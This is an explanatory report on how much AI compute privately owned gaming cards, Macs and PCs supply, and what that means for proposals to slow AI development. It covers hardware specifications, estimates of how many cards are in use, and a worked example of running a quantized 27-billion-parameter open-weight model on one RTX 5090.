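# Consumer gaming hardware as a floor of widely distributed AI compute

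## What consumer AI hardware is and why it might set a floor

Consumer hardware is the gaming graphics cards, Macs, PCs and phones that companies sell to individuals. It differs from the accelerators that companies such as NVIDIA sell for data centres, where thousands of chips work together on one artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most people bought their devices to play games, edit video or write email. Many of these devices can also run AI models, and some can partly retrain a model or help train a new one.

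Several proposals for slowing AI development would restrict data centres and the chips inside them but leave privately owned devices in place. The compute floor is the AI computing power that would remain in private hands under such restrictions. The size of this floor affects both how far any slowdown could go and selective slowing, which means holding back some AI developments, usually the riskiest, while others continue.

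### Models, weights and computing power

The models behind chatbots and image generators are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called the model's parameters, or weights. A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces its answer one token at a time. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. The developer can keep later versions private but cannot take back copies people already have.

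Training sets a model's weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, during pre-training chips analyse a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly to fit it better, pass the adjustment to the other chips and start on the next batch. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Training takes far more computation than a single use of the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that needed a great deal of computing power to train can run on much cheaper equipment once trained.

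A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Developers measure the computation used in training in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and analysts use that speed as a unit called the H100-equivalent. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and assume that chips reach 30% of their peak speed in practice. On those figures, one H100 would have needed about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would have needed about eleven weeks. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so two collections of chips with the same number of them can differ greatly in memory and in how fast the chips exchange data.

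### What decides whether a device can run a model

Memory capacity is the first constraint, because the model's weights have to fit. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, reduces that to 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, usually with some loss of accuracy. The device also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

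Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second, usually sets the speed of a home system. To produce one token, the chip must read every weight that the calculation uses. A card that reads 900 gigabytes per second can therefore produce at most 60 tokens per second with the 15-gigabyte model, and one that reads 90 gigabytes per second can produce at most six. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how the single channel between processor and memory held back neural networks for decades. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the reading by using only a small part of their parameters for each token, although the device must normally still store the whole model.

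For a single user, memory limits inference speed more than arithmetic does. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two FLOP per parameter per token, so the 30-billion-parameter model needs 60 billion FLOP for each token. A card capable of 100 trillion FLOP per second could do the arithmetic for more than 1,600 tokens a second, but its memory allows only 60. Arithmetic speed matters much more in training, which takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token over a trillion tokens or more. Running nonstop at full speed, the same card would need 57 years to train the model on one trillion tokens.

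Fast memory is also the most expensive component of a data-centre AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan put it at nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips and expect this expense to keep favouring well-funded developers.

### Why chips built for games suit neural networks

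A video game has to compute the position and colour of a very large number of points many times a second, applying the same simple operations to each. A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits this work because it does many simple calculations side by side, while an ordinary processor is good at long and varied sequences of instructions. Much of the work is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies and sums grids of numbers, and neural networks consist largely of the same operation.

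According to Hooker, most of the algorithms behind modern neural networks existed decades before anyone could make large ones work, and the specialised neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s failed partly because no consumer market paid for their development. Graphics chips had such a market, but researchers only began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber credits the huge, competitive games market with driving down GPU prices, and says that GPUs can speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

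Today's data-centre accelerators descend from consumer gaming cards. They now have much better memory and links between chips, and they cost far more, at tens of thousands of dollars each. Both still do the same underlying arithmetic, so a rule against chips that can do AI calculations would also cover gaming cards. A rule aimed at data-centre chips is more practical, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that these made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022.

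### Slowing some technologies and not others

Selective slowing is part of a wider idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A watertight ban looked especially hard if the technology needed neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. On this view, people can still influence the rate at which technologies arrive, and perhaps the order. Bostrom therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that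 reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons.

AI hardware is hard to place in this scheme. Making advanced chips requires some of the most complex factories in existence, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. But someone who already owns a chip can run it from a wall socket.

Later authors turned Bostrom's recommendation into something closer to a policy tool. The working paper *Differential technology development* pointed to the preferential advancement of low-emission technologies as a model for other fields. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the principle and proposed delaying or halting technologies that raise risk while advancing defensive technologies, safety technologies and safer substitutes. For this to work, somebody has to foresee what a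 technology will do, and somebody has to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. judge that both are sometimes possible. Widely owned hardware threatens the second condition, because a government that wants to delay an AI capability needs some control over the equipment that produces it.

Sastry and colleagues call some computing power "ungovernable", meaning that controls on it would either fail or do unwarranted collateral damage, and they advise governments to leave consumer-scale computing out of most controls. They acknowledge that ungovernable computing power will support more capabilities, including risky ones, as hardware and algorithms improve. They propose using the larger, more governable machines in the meantime to build defences, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

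Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, draws a similar line in *d/acc* (2025), an essay in favour of speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power. Critics had told him that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, accelerating good technologies is too slow and it is also necessary to "slow down the bad". He replied with two strategies. The milder is legal liability for harm, and the stronger is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would carry a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign an authorisation every week. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin sees the nuisance of the weekly check as an advantage because it would discourage extending the scheme to them. In *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’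 Call* (March 2026), Basu reported that Buterin preferred this kind of capability to the pause on AI data centres that the US senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

### The floor argument

Both proposals exempt consumer devices as a matter of choice. The floor argument holds that governments have little choice about it:

1. Very many people already own hardware that can do AI calculations, and they own it for other reasons.
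2. That hardware can run AI models, adapt them or help to train them.
3. No government could realistically recall it.
4. Therefore no slowdown can push AI below the level that this hardware supports.

People own AI-capable chips for reasons other than AI, which weakens the popular comparison with nuclear materials. Sastry and colleagues liken chips to uranium and training to enrichment, but caution that the analogy is imperfect. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that enrichment is an industrial process plainly distinct from anything a consumer does, whereas AI chips are "omni-use" because they are optimised versions of things that billions of people have. This objection applies much more strongly to controls on all capable chips than to controls on large clusters, which hardly any household could afford and which inspectors can tell apart from ordinary computing without much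 intrusion.

The obstacles to recalling consumer hardware are mainly political. A state could in principle confiscate graphics cards or require a kill switch in every laptop. Buterin calls such an effort dystopian, and Sastry and colleagues worry about privacy and the concentration of power. The stock could also shrink without a recall, because devices wear out and their replacements come from the same supply chain as AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the makers of memory for AI chips also supply gaming consoles and smartphones, and that demand for AI chips raised prices for those industries in 2025. If new consumer devices became scarce or weaker, the floor could fall over several years. The floor also depends on the software available. If developers stopped publishing model weights, people with home computers would have only the models already in circulation and whatever they could make from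 them.

Improving methods, by contrast, raise the floor. Epoch AI estimates, from a statistical analysis of frontier models, that reaching a given capability takes around six times less training compute each year. If that rate held for three years, the same hardware could train models that would need 216 times as much compute today. Buterin's own rule of thumb is that whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, which is why *d/acc* treats a hardware pause as a stopgap. Neither figure is reliable for a world with restricted data centres, because researchers find and test many of the improvements on large clusters. Restrictions severe enough to make the floor important might also slow its rise.

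### Three claims that need separate evidence

The phrase "run, adapt or train" in the second premise covers three claims of very different strength, and people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

The weakest claim is that home hardware can run existing models. This requires published weights, enough memory to hold them and enough bandwidth to run them at a tolerable speed. If the claim is true, a slowdown could still prevent new capabilities, but it cannot take away those already in circulation.

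A stronger claim is that people can adapt existing models at home, giving them new skills or removing restrictions that the developer trained in. Adaptation is a form of training, so it needs more memory and arithmetic than inference, but it starts from weights for which someone else has already done most of the computation. If this claim is true, published models are only a starting point for what people can run at home, and the safeguards built into them offer limited protection.

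The third claim is that home hardware, presumably in very large pools, can produce models better than today's best. Only if this claim is true could AI's most advanced capabilities keep growing despite a halt to data centres. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) comes close to it, arguing that networks of small actors can train capable models if developers can split training into pieces that suit consumer devices. But capable models need not be better than today's best. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale diminish, so developers with little computing power may end up close to those with a lot, and limits on total compute may not stop frontier capability from spreading everywhere. That would narrow the gap between small and large developers without putting the small ones ahead.

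Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that training a frontier model across ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Kryś and colleagues are more open to the prospect, since newer methods often cut the communication between machines by a factor of up to 500. They add that these methods do not reduce the computation a model needs, and that the largest companies can adopt any useful technique themselves. They also found no precise estimate of how much consumer computing power anyone could pool.

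Some of this disagreement depends on what "today's best" refers to. As methods improve, home hardware gets closer each year to matching the best systems of a fixed date, but it may never match the newest systems while data centres keep advancing them. A complete freeze on data centres would stop those advances, making the two comparisons the same.

Each claim can be tested separately. Running a large model on a gaming card or a cluster of Macs tests the first, and fine-tuning a model at home tests the second. The third depends on what people have managed to train over the internet and whose machines they used.

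## How much computing power people own

Nobody keeps a register of graphics cards, so the compute floor has to be estimated from the number of cards in use and their average speed relative to an H100. Manufacturers publish the speeds, but the number of cards is harder to estimate and accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total.

### One gaming card against one data-centre chip

NVIDIA's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025. The table compares it with the H100 and the newer B300, which brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The specifications come from NVIDIA, which presented the B300's memory and link speed at a chip conference (NVIDIA, 2025). The RTX 5090's launch price comes from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on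 RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 210 | 990 | about 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 419 | about 1,980 | about 5,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,792 | 3,350 | up to 8,000 |
| Link to other chips, both directions (gigabytes per second) | about 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
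| Maximum power (watts) | 575 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | tens of thousands of dollars | tens of thousands of dollars |

At 16-bit precision, an RTX 5090 provides 0.21 H100-equivalents of computing power. Five would slightly exceed the arithmetic speed of an H100 and would have cost about $10,000 at launch, so gaming cards are a cheap source of raw arithmetic. But an RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards through the PC's expansion slot, at one-seventh of the speed of an H100 and one-fourteenth of the speed of a B300.

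These comparisons are easy to get wrong because manufacturers list several speeds for the same chip. NVIDIA's product page for the *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which makes the card look more than three times as fast as an H100. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros that follow a set pattern. It is sixteen times the 16-bit speed in the table. The card also has two 16-bit speeds. A chip multiplying matrices has to keep a running sum, and the RTX 5090 is twice as fast when it keeps that sum at 16 bits instead of 32. Developers generally train with the 32-bit sum, and the H100's 990 trillion assumes it too. With the 16-bit sum, the gaming card would count as 0.42 of an H100.

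Few people own an RTX 5090. By the stricter measure, the RTX 4090 (2022) provides 0.17 H100-equivalents, the RTX 5080 0.11 and the RTX 3090 (2020) 0.07, based on NVIDIA's figures. Mainstream cards are even slower.

### Counting the cards

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics industry, counts the separate graphics cards that manufacturers ship for desktop PCs. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* that manufacturers shipped 44.8 million cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter. Including the first quarter of 2026, shipments totaled about 80 million cards in 21 months.

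Sales before then were lower. Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) lists 8.1 million cards for the third quarter of 2024. If that was a typical quarter for the preceding years, manufacturers shipped about 185 million cards in the five years to September 2026. The firm's forecasts of the number of cards in use are of similar size but vary widely. In December 2024 it expected 119 million by 2028, and in its report on the second quarter of 2026 it expected 193 million by 2030.

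The best evidence for the average speed is a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Players opt in, and Valve publishes only percentages. The most common card in November 2026 was the RTX 5070, with 3.68% of surveyed systems, according to the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu (*Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026). A month earlier it had tied with the RTX 3060, a card from 2021, according to Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026). At 16 bits, the RTX 3060 performs about 25 trillion operations per second and the RTX 5070 about 62 trillion, or 0.026 and 0.062 H100-equivalents. These figures are reasonable lower and upper limits for the average. A middle value of 0.04 allows for many 8-gigabyte cards near the bottom of that range and a few much faster ones.

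| Case | Cards in use | H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 million | 0.026 | 3.1 million |
| Middle | 190 million | 0.04 | 7.6 million |
| High | 290 million | 0.062 | 18 million |

The high case adds 100 million gaming laptops to the desktop cards. That number is a guess, but laptops are clearly a large group. HotHardware reported that in July 2026 the laptop version of the RTX 4060 was the second most common graphics chip on Steam. The high case also overstates the laptops' speed, because laptop chips run slower than the desktop cards with the same names.

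Macs would change the total only slightly. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, so any count is rough. If 100 million Macs are in use and average 5 trillion operations per second, they add half a million H100-equivalents. Macs matter mainly because a few versions have enough memory to hold AI models too large for any gaming card. Ordinary PCs add even less per machine. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, counts 72.8 million graphics processors shipped for PCs in the third quarter of 2026, but most of these are small units inside the main processor.

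### How many cards have enough memory

A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 15 gigabytes, so it barely fits on a 16-gigabyte card. HardverFokusz.hu reports that in the November 2026 survey, 35% of systems had 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21% had 12, 17% had 16 and 2.3% had 24. About one system in five therefore had at least 16 gigabytes, and slightly more than one in fifty had at least 24, including the few with larger cards such as the RTX 5090.

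Even one in five may be too high. In July the survey put 16-gigabyte systems at 25.9%, ahead of every other size. HotHardware doubted that result because the most popular cards all had less memory, and suspected that Valve was counting PCs whose graphics processor borrows from the main memory. In November, Valve probably changed how it sorts graphics memory, according to *Zmiana warty na Steamie*, a report on the Polish games site GRYOnline.pl. If so, the fall from July to November is more a correction than a change in what people own.

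In the middle case of 190 million cards, these shares give about 37 million cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and 4.4 million with 24. If all the 24-gigabyte cards were RTX 4090s, they would equal about 740,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the middle-case total. This smaller figure is the relevant floor for models that need 24 gigabytes on one card.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales covered more than 15 million H100-equivalents at its release in January 2026. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation, allowing three months for installation. The middle estimate for gaming cards is 38% of the 20 million sold and nearly twice the combined total of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Epoch AI puts at under 4 million.

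But the data-centre stock is growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have been sold that year. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, about 33 million H100-equivalents would be sold in 2026, bringing the stock to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Gaming cards would then equal about 14% of the total in the middle case, 6% in the low case and 34% in the high case.

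Peddie estimates that manufacturers shipped 3.75 million data-centre GPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second. If each was about as fast as a B300, they added more than 9 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds the middle estimate for all gaming cards in use combined. The 11.2 million desktop cards shipped in the same quarter added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, even if they averaged the speed of an RTX 5070. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a further 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, which the GPU count excludes, shipped through the chip company Broadcom that quarter.

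### Why the total misleads

Adding up H100-equivalents treats 190 million separate cards as if they were one machine. Several factors make the usable computing power much smaller for training, but one makes it larger for running models.

The simplest limit is time. Data-centre operators try to keep their chips busy around the clock, while a gaming card is free for AI work only when its owner has the computer on and is not playing. If every card ran AI work for eight hours a day, the middle total would fall from 7.6 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Few owners would agree to that, and the volunteer projects described later give some evidence of how many would.

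Owners pay for the electricity their cards use. Matching one H100 with RTX 5090s takes about 2.7 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100 itself. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is almost $10 a day instead of $2.50, not counting the rest of the computer. If all the cards in the middle case were as efficient as the RTX 5090, they would draw about 20 gigawatts at full load, and most are less efficient. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. Those chips provide about twice as much computation as the gaming cards would.

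Memory and the connections between chips matter more for large-scale training. Matching the memory of one B300 takes 36 cards with 8 gigabytes each, and those cards would have to pass data to one another constantly. A B300 can send 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in its rack. A home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second sends 0.0125 gigabytes per second, which is 72,000 times less. Techniques for training over the internet reduce how much data the machines exchange, but they have to make up for that difference in speed.

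Ownership of gaming hardware is also scattered. By contrast, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each of these companies can decide internally to assign a hundred thousand chips to one project. Anyone assembling the same capacity from gaming cards would need the consent of millions of people, or would have to take over their computers without permission.

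H100-equivalents understate what gaming cards can do when running a model. In memory bandwidth, which matters most for a single user, the RTX 5090 reaches 53% of the H100, compared with 21% in arithmetic. The RTX 3090 reaches 28%, compared with 7%. Measured by bandwidth, the floor would be roughly two to four times as large. Data centres recover much of the difference by serving many users at once, because reading the weights from memory once can then produce a token for each user. A person at home asking one question at a time cannot do this, but needs only enough speed for one user.

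The total is therefore a poor guide to what people could train together. It is a somewhat better guide to how many could run a model on their own, because any of those 37 million cards with 16 gigabytes can run a suitable model by itself.

### How the memory shortage affects the floor

TSMC manufactures the RTX 5090 on a version of its 4-nanometre process, the same generation it uses for the H100 and B300. Gaming cards and AI chips use different types of memory, but the companies that make both types can shift production towards the more profitable one, which since late 2025 has been memory for AI.

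The effect on sales took time to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* reported that shipments reached that level in the second quarter of 2026 because buyers were trying to get ahead of further price rises. Shipments then fell by 9.9% in the third quarter, when they normally rise by 13.6%. Peddie blames memory and component costs that "surged as AI demand absorbed supply", and purchases that people had already brought forward. Shipments of separate graphics chips for all PCs, including laptops, were 11% lower than a year earlier.

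The shortage has so far slowed the growth of the floor but not reversed it. Manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop cards in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 33 million in the same months of 2025. Peddie expects annual shipments to drop to 33.6 million by 2028. Even then, if the new cards were as fast as the RTX 5070, they would add about 2 million H100-equivalents a year, probably more than would be lost as people throw away old cards.

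Shortages may limit the amount of memory on each card more than the number of cards. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, describes steady growth in graphics memory from one generation to the next and warns that shortages could lead manufacturers to keep capacities the same for longer. There are also signs of a decline. NVIDIA re-released the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 in 2026, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, and card makers returned to it because newer cards were scarce and expensive, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Visszatért a 16 GB RAM és az RTX 3060 a Steamre* (2026). The latter article adds that customers have booked the production of SK hynix, one of the main memory makers, until 2029. High-memory Macs are more exposed to the shortage than most PCs, because memory is what distinguishes them and owners cannot add more later.

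Higher prices also make people keep their hardware longer. In March 2026 Jon Peddie told I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, that customers who would normally replace their PCs and graphics cards were "holding off". The RTX 3060 was still among the most common cards five years after its launch, although some of those cards are newer because of the re-release. No good survey of failure rates exists, but if production stopped completely and a fifth of the remaining cards went out of use each year, about a third would be left after five years. If only a tenth did, which seems more likely when no replacement is for sale, 59% would be left.

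Restricting data centres alone would probably raise the floor. It would remove the customers who are outbidding gamers for memory and chip production, so memory and chip makers would look for other buyers. Cards would become cheaper, and manufacturers could afford to give them more memory. To keep the floor from rising, a government would also have to limit production for consumers. Buterin's proposal and the advice of Sastry and colleagues both avoid such a limit.

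## A large language model on one gaming card

Qwen3.8 27B is an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. It can read text and images, write code and operate other software. It is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. This section examines how it runs on one RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, to test the claim that home hardware can run existing models. Epoch AI estimates that models of this size trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

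### Fitting the weights into memory

At 16 bits per weight, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes, far more than the card holds. At 8 bits they take up 27 gigabytes, which leaves five for everything else, and at 4 bits they take up 13.5 gigabytes.

Real 4-bit files are larger than this sum suggests. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, bernhardbrieger, used a home PC with an RTX 5090 to reduce the model from 55.6 to 20.6 gigabytes (*Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*). Much of the excess comes from parts that people prefer to leave at 16 bits. For example, the model has a table that turns each of about 248,000 possible tokens into 5,120 numbers, and a second table of the same size for choosing the next token. At 16 bits, each table takes up 2.5 gigabytes.

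The smaller files are still useful. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes using a 17-gigabyte version to build a small web tool and to run a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files and execute commands by itself. But 17 gigabytes is slightly too much for a 16-gigabyte card. About 33 million of the roughly 37 million cards with at least 16 gigabytes have less than 24, so their owners need a smaller model, lower precision or some of the PC's main memory.

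### The key-value cache

The card also has to store a record of the text so far. Before choosing a new token, the model compares the current position with earlier tokens, a step known as attention. For this purpose each attention layer computes two sets of numbers for every token: a key, which helps to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which carries the information that later tokens take from it. Recomputing them at every step would be very slow, so the software keeps them in the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is:

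2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

According to Qwen, the Alibaba laboratory that made the model, only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention. Each of those 16 has four key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each key or value contains 256 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the cache therefore needs 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The other 48 layers compress the text into a state of fixed size. If they used full attention too, the cache would be four times as large.

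By default, the model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, or about 200,000 English words. A cache for that much text takes 17.2 gigabytes at 16 bits and 8.6 at 8 bits. The table adds an 8-bit cache to the weights.

| Bits per weight | Weights alone (GB) | With 62,000 tokens of text (GB) | With 262,144 tokens of text (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 | 56 | 62.6 |
| 8 | 27 | 29 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 22.1 |

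The most detailed measurements on an RTX 5090 come from gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the page for a 4-bit version of the model made for that card. The model's weights take up 20.2 gigabytes (18.8 in the binary units software often reports). The full cache brings the total to 28.8 gigabytes, which just fits on the card. Another 4-bit version, from the company Unsloth, is about four gigabytes larger and leaves room for only 77,000 tokens.

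Storing the cache at low precision probably reduces accuracy only slightly. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) pools three early comparisons of 4-bit and 16-bit attention on programming and command-line tasks. The average difference was 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 2.1. The comparisons used different hardware and settings, so the result is only a rough guide.

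### How quantization works

The simplest kind of quantization rounds weights in blocks. A block might contain the four weights 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.06. Four bits can represent sixteen values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring sign, is 0.70, so the software chooses a scale of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 1, −7, 3 and 1, along with the scale itself. When the model runs, the card multiplies each stored number by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

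One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block much less precise. If the second weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would all become zero. Smaller blocks limit this error to fewer weights, but they need more scales. NVFP4, the NVIDIA format that gittensor-model-hub used, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it uses an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The format's sixteen values are also closer together near zero, where most weights are.

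GPTQ, a method from 2022, is designed to preserve what each layer computes, even if some weights end up further from their original values. It runs sample text through the model and records the inputs to every layer. Then it rounds the layer's weights a column at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to make up for the error. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs, usually about equal, by 0.33 and 0.44 and adds the results. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.70 instead of 0.77. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.03 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.47 to 0.5, for a closer total of 0.80. In a real layer, GPTQ calculates these corrections from how strongly the inputs vary together.

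AWQ, published in 2023, reduces rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest inputs, because errors there affect the output most. Keeping these weights at 16 bits would complicate the calculation, so AWQ multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. The product stays the same, but the rounding error shrinks. With a scale of 0.1, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.05. If AWQ doubles the weight first, the same rounding changes its original value by at most 0.025. Too large a factor would increase the scale for the whole block and add rounding error to the other weights, so AWQ uses sample text to find a good compromise.

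Both methods start from a finished model. A developer can also train a model to tolerate low precision. The model calculates with rounded weights while the training software adjusts a more precise copy, so the weights settle at values that still work after rounding. OpenAI did this in the post-training of gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. Most of their weights are stored in a 4-bit format with one scale per block of 32, and the smaller model, with 21 billion parameters, fits on a 16-gigabyte card. Training this way is expensive for large models, so people at home mostly rely on methods such as GPTQ and AWQ.

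### What lower precision costs

Large models lose little accuracy at 4 bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason at length before answering. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, and how much longer their reasoning became.

| Model and method | Accuracy at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Extra reasoning at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
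|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, GPTQ | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3 30B, AWQ | 74.8% | 74.1% | 68.4% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B, GPTQ | 72.5% | 71.6% | 67.1% | 12% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B, AWQ | 72.5% | 73.2% | 45.7% | 8% | 276% |

None of the tests had more than 100 questions, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The small model's collapse at 3 bits is far too large to be chance. The larger model held up much better, especially with GPTQ. This is encouraging for owners of 16-gigabyte cards, because at 3 bits the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 10 gigabytes, plus scales and any parts left at higher precision.

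Longer reasoning can cancel the speed gained by running a model at 4 bits instead of 16. Lian and colleagues' 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but on one test the 4-billion-parameter model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at 16 bits.

Two bits are usually too few. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 2-bit models more often repeated themselves in loops or ran out of tokens before finishing. The effect was mild in a 32-billion-parameter model and much stronger in an 8-billion-parameter one. Training for low precision recovers some of the loss. The method in *Right On Q* (2026) trains a 2-bit model on reasoning it has generated itself. A 4-billion-parameter 2-bit model trained this way did better on average than an 8-billion-parameter one reduced to 2 bits with the competing methods.

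Agents take many steps in a row, so small errors have more chances to matter. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents that use software tools to look up records and change settings. At 4 bits, the final score did not change significantly for any of the ten combinations of model and task. But the share of tool calls in which Google's Gemma 4 31B named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

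The score hardly moved because the test allowed ten failed calls per task, which usually gave the model time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results allowing only two, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind the 16-bit one. The ten-failure result would be misleading for tasks where a wrong action can't be undone. A prompt that told the model to diagnose and correct each failed call removed most of the errors. The researchers found no significant damage in any model at 8 bits.

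Quantization mostly made a model's existing full-precision mistakes more frequent. Qwen3.6 27B, the direct predecessor of Qwen3.8 27B, named a nonexistent tool in 0.38% of its calls at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits. This suggests that quantization would add few such errors in Qwen3.8 27B but does not guarantee it, since the rate for the older Qwen3.5 27B rose from 0.26% to 1.21%.

Other studies of agents also find that scores stay stable at lower precision. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B completed as many runs at 8 bits as at 16, and one more at 4 bits. Qwen3.8 27B completed four more at 8 bits than at 16. Two of those gains depended on speed, because the 16-bit version would have run out of time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy but use their tools differently and fail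 in different ways. 4 bits is therefore a reasonable choice for a model of about 30 billion parameters, as long as someone checks its individual actions as well as its results.

### How fast the card can generate text

Memory bandwidth sets the upper limit on speed, and the cache adds to what the card has to read for each token:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read + bytes of cache read)

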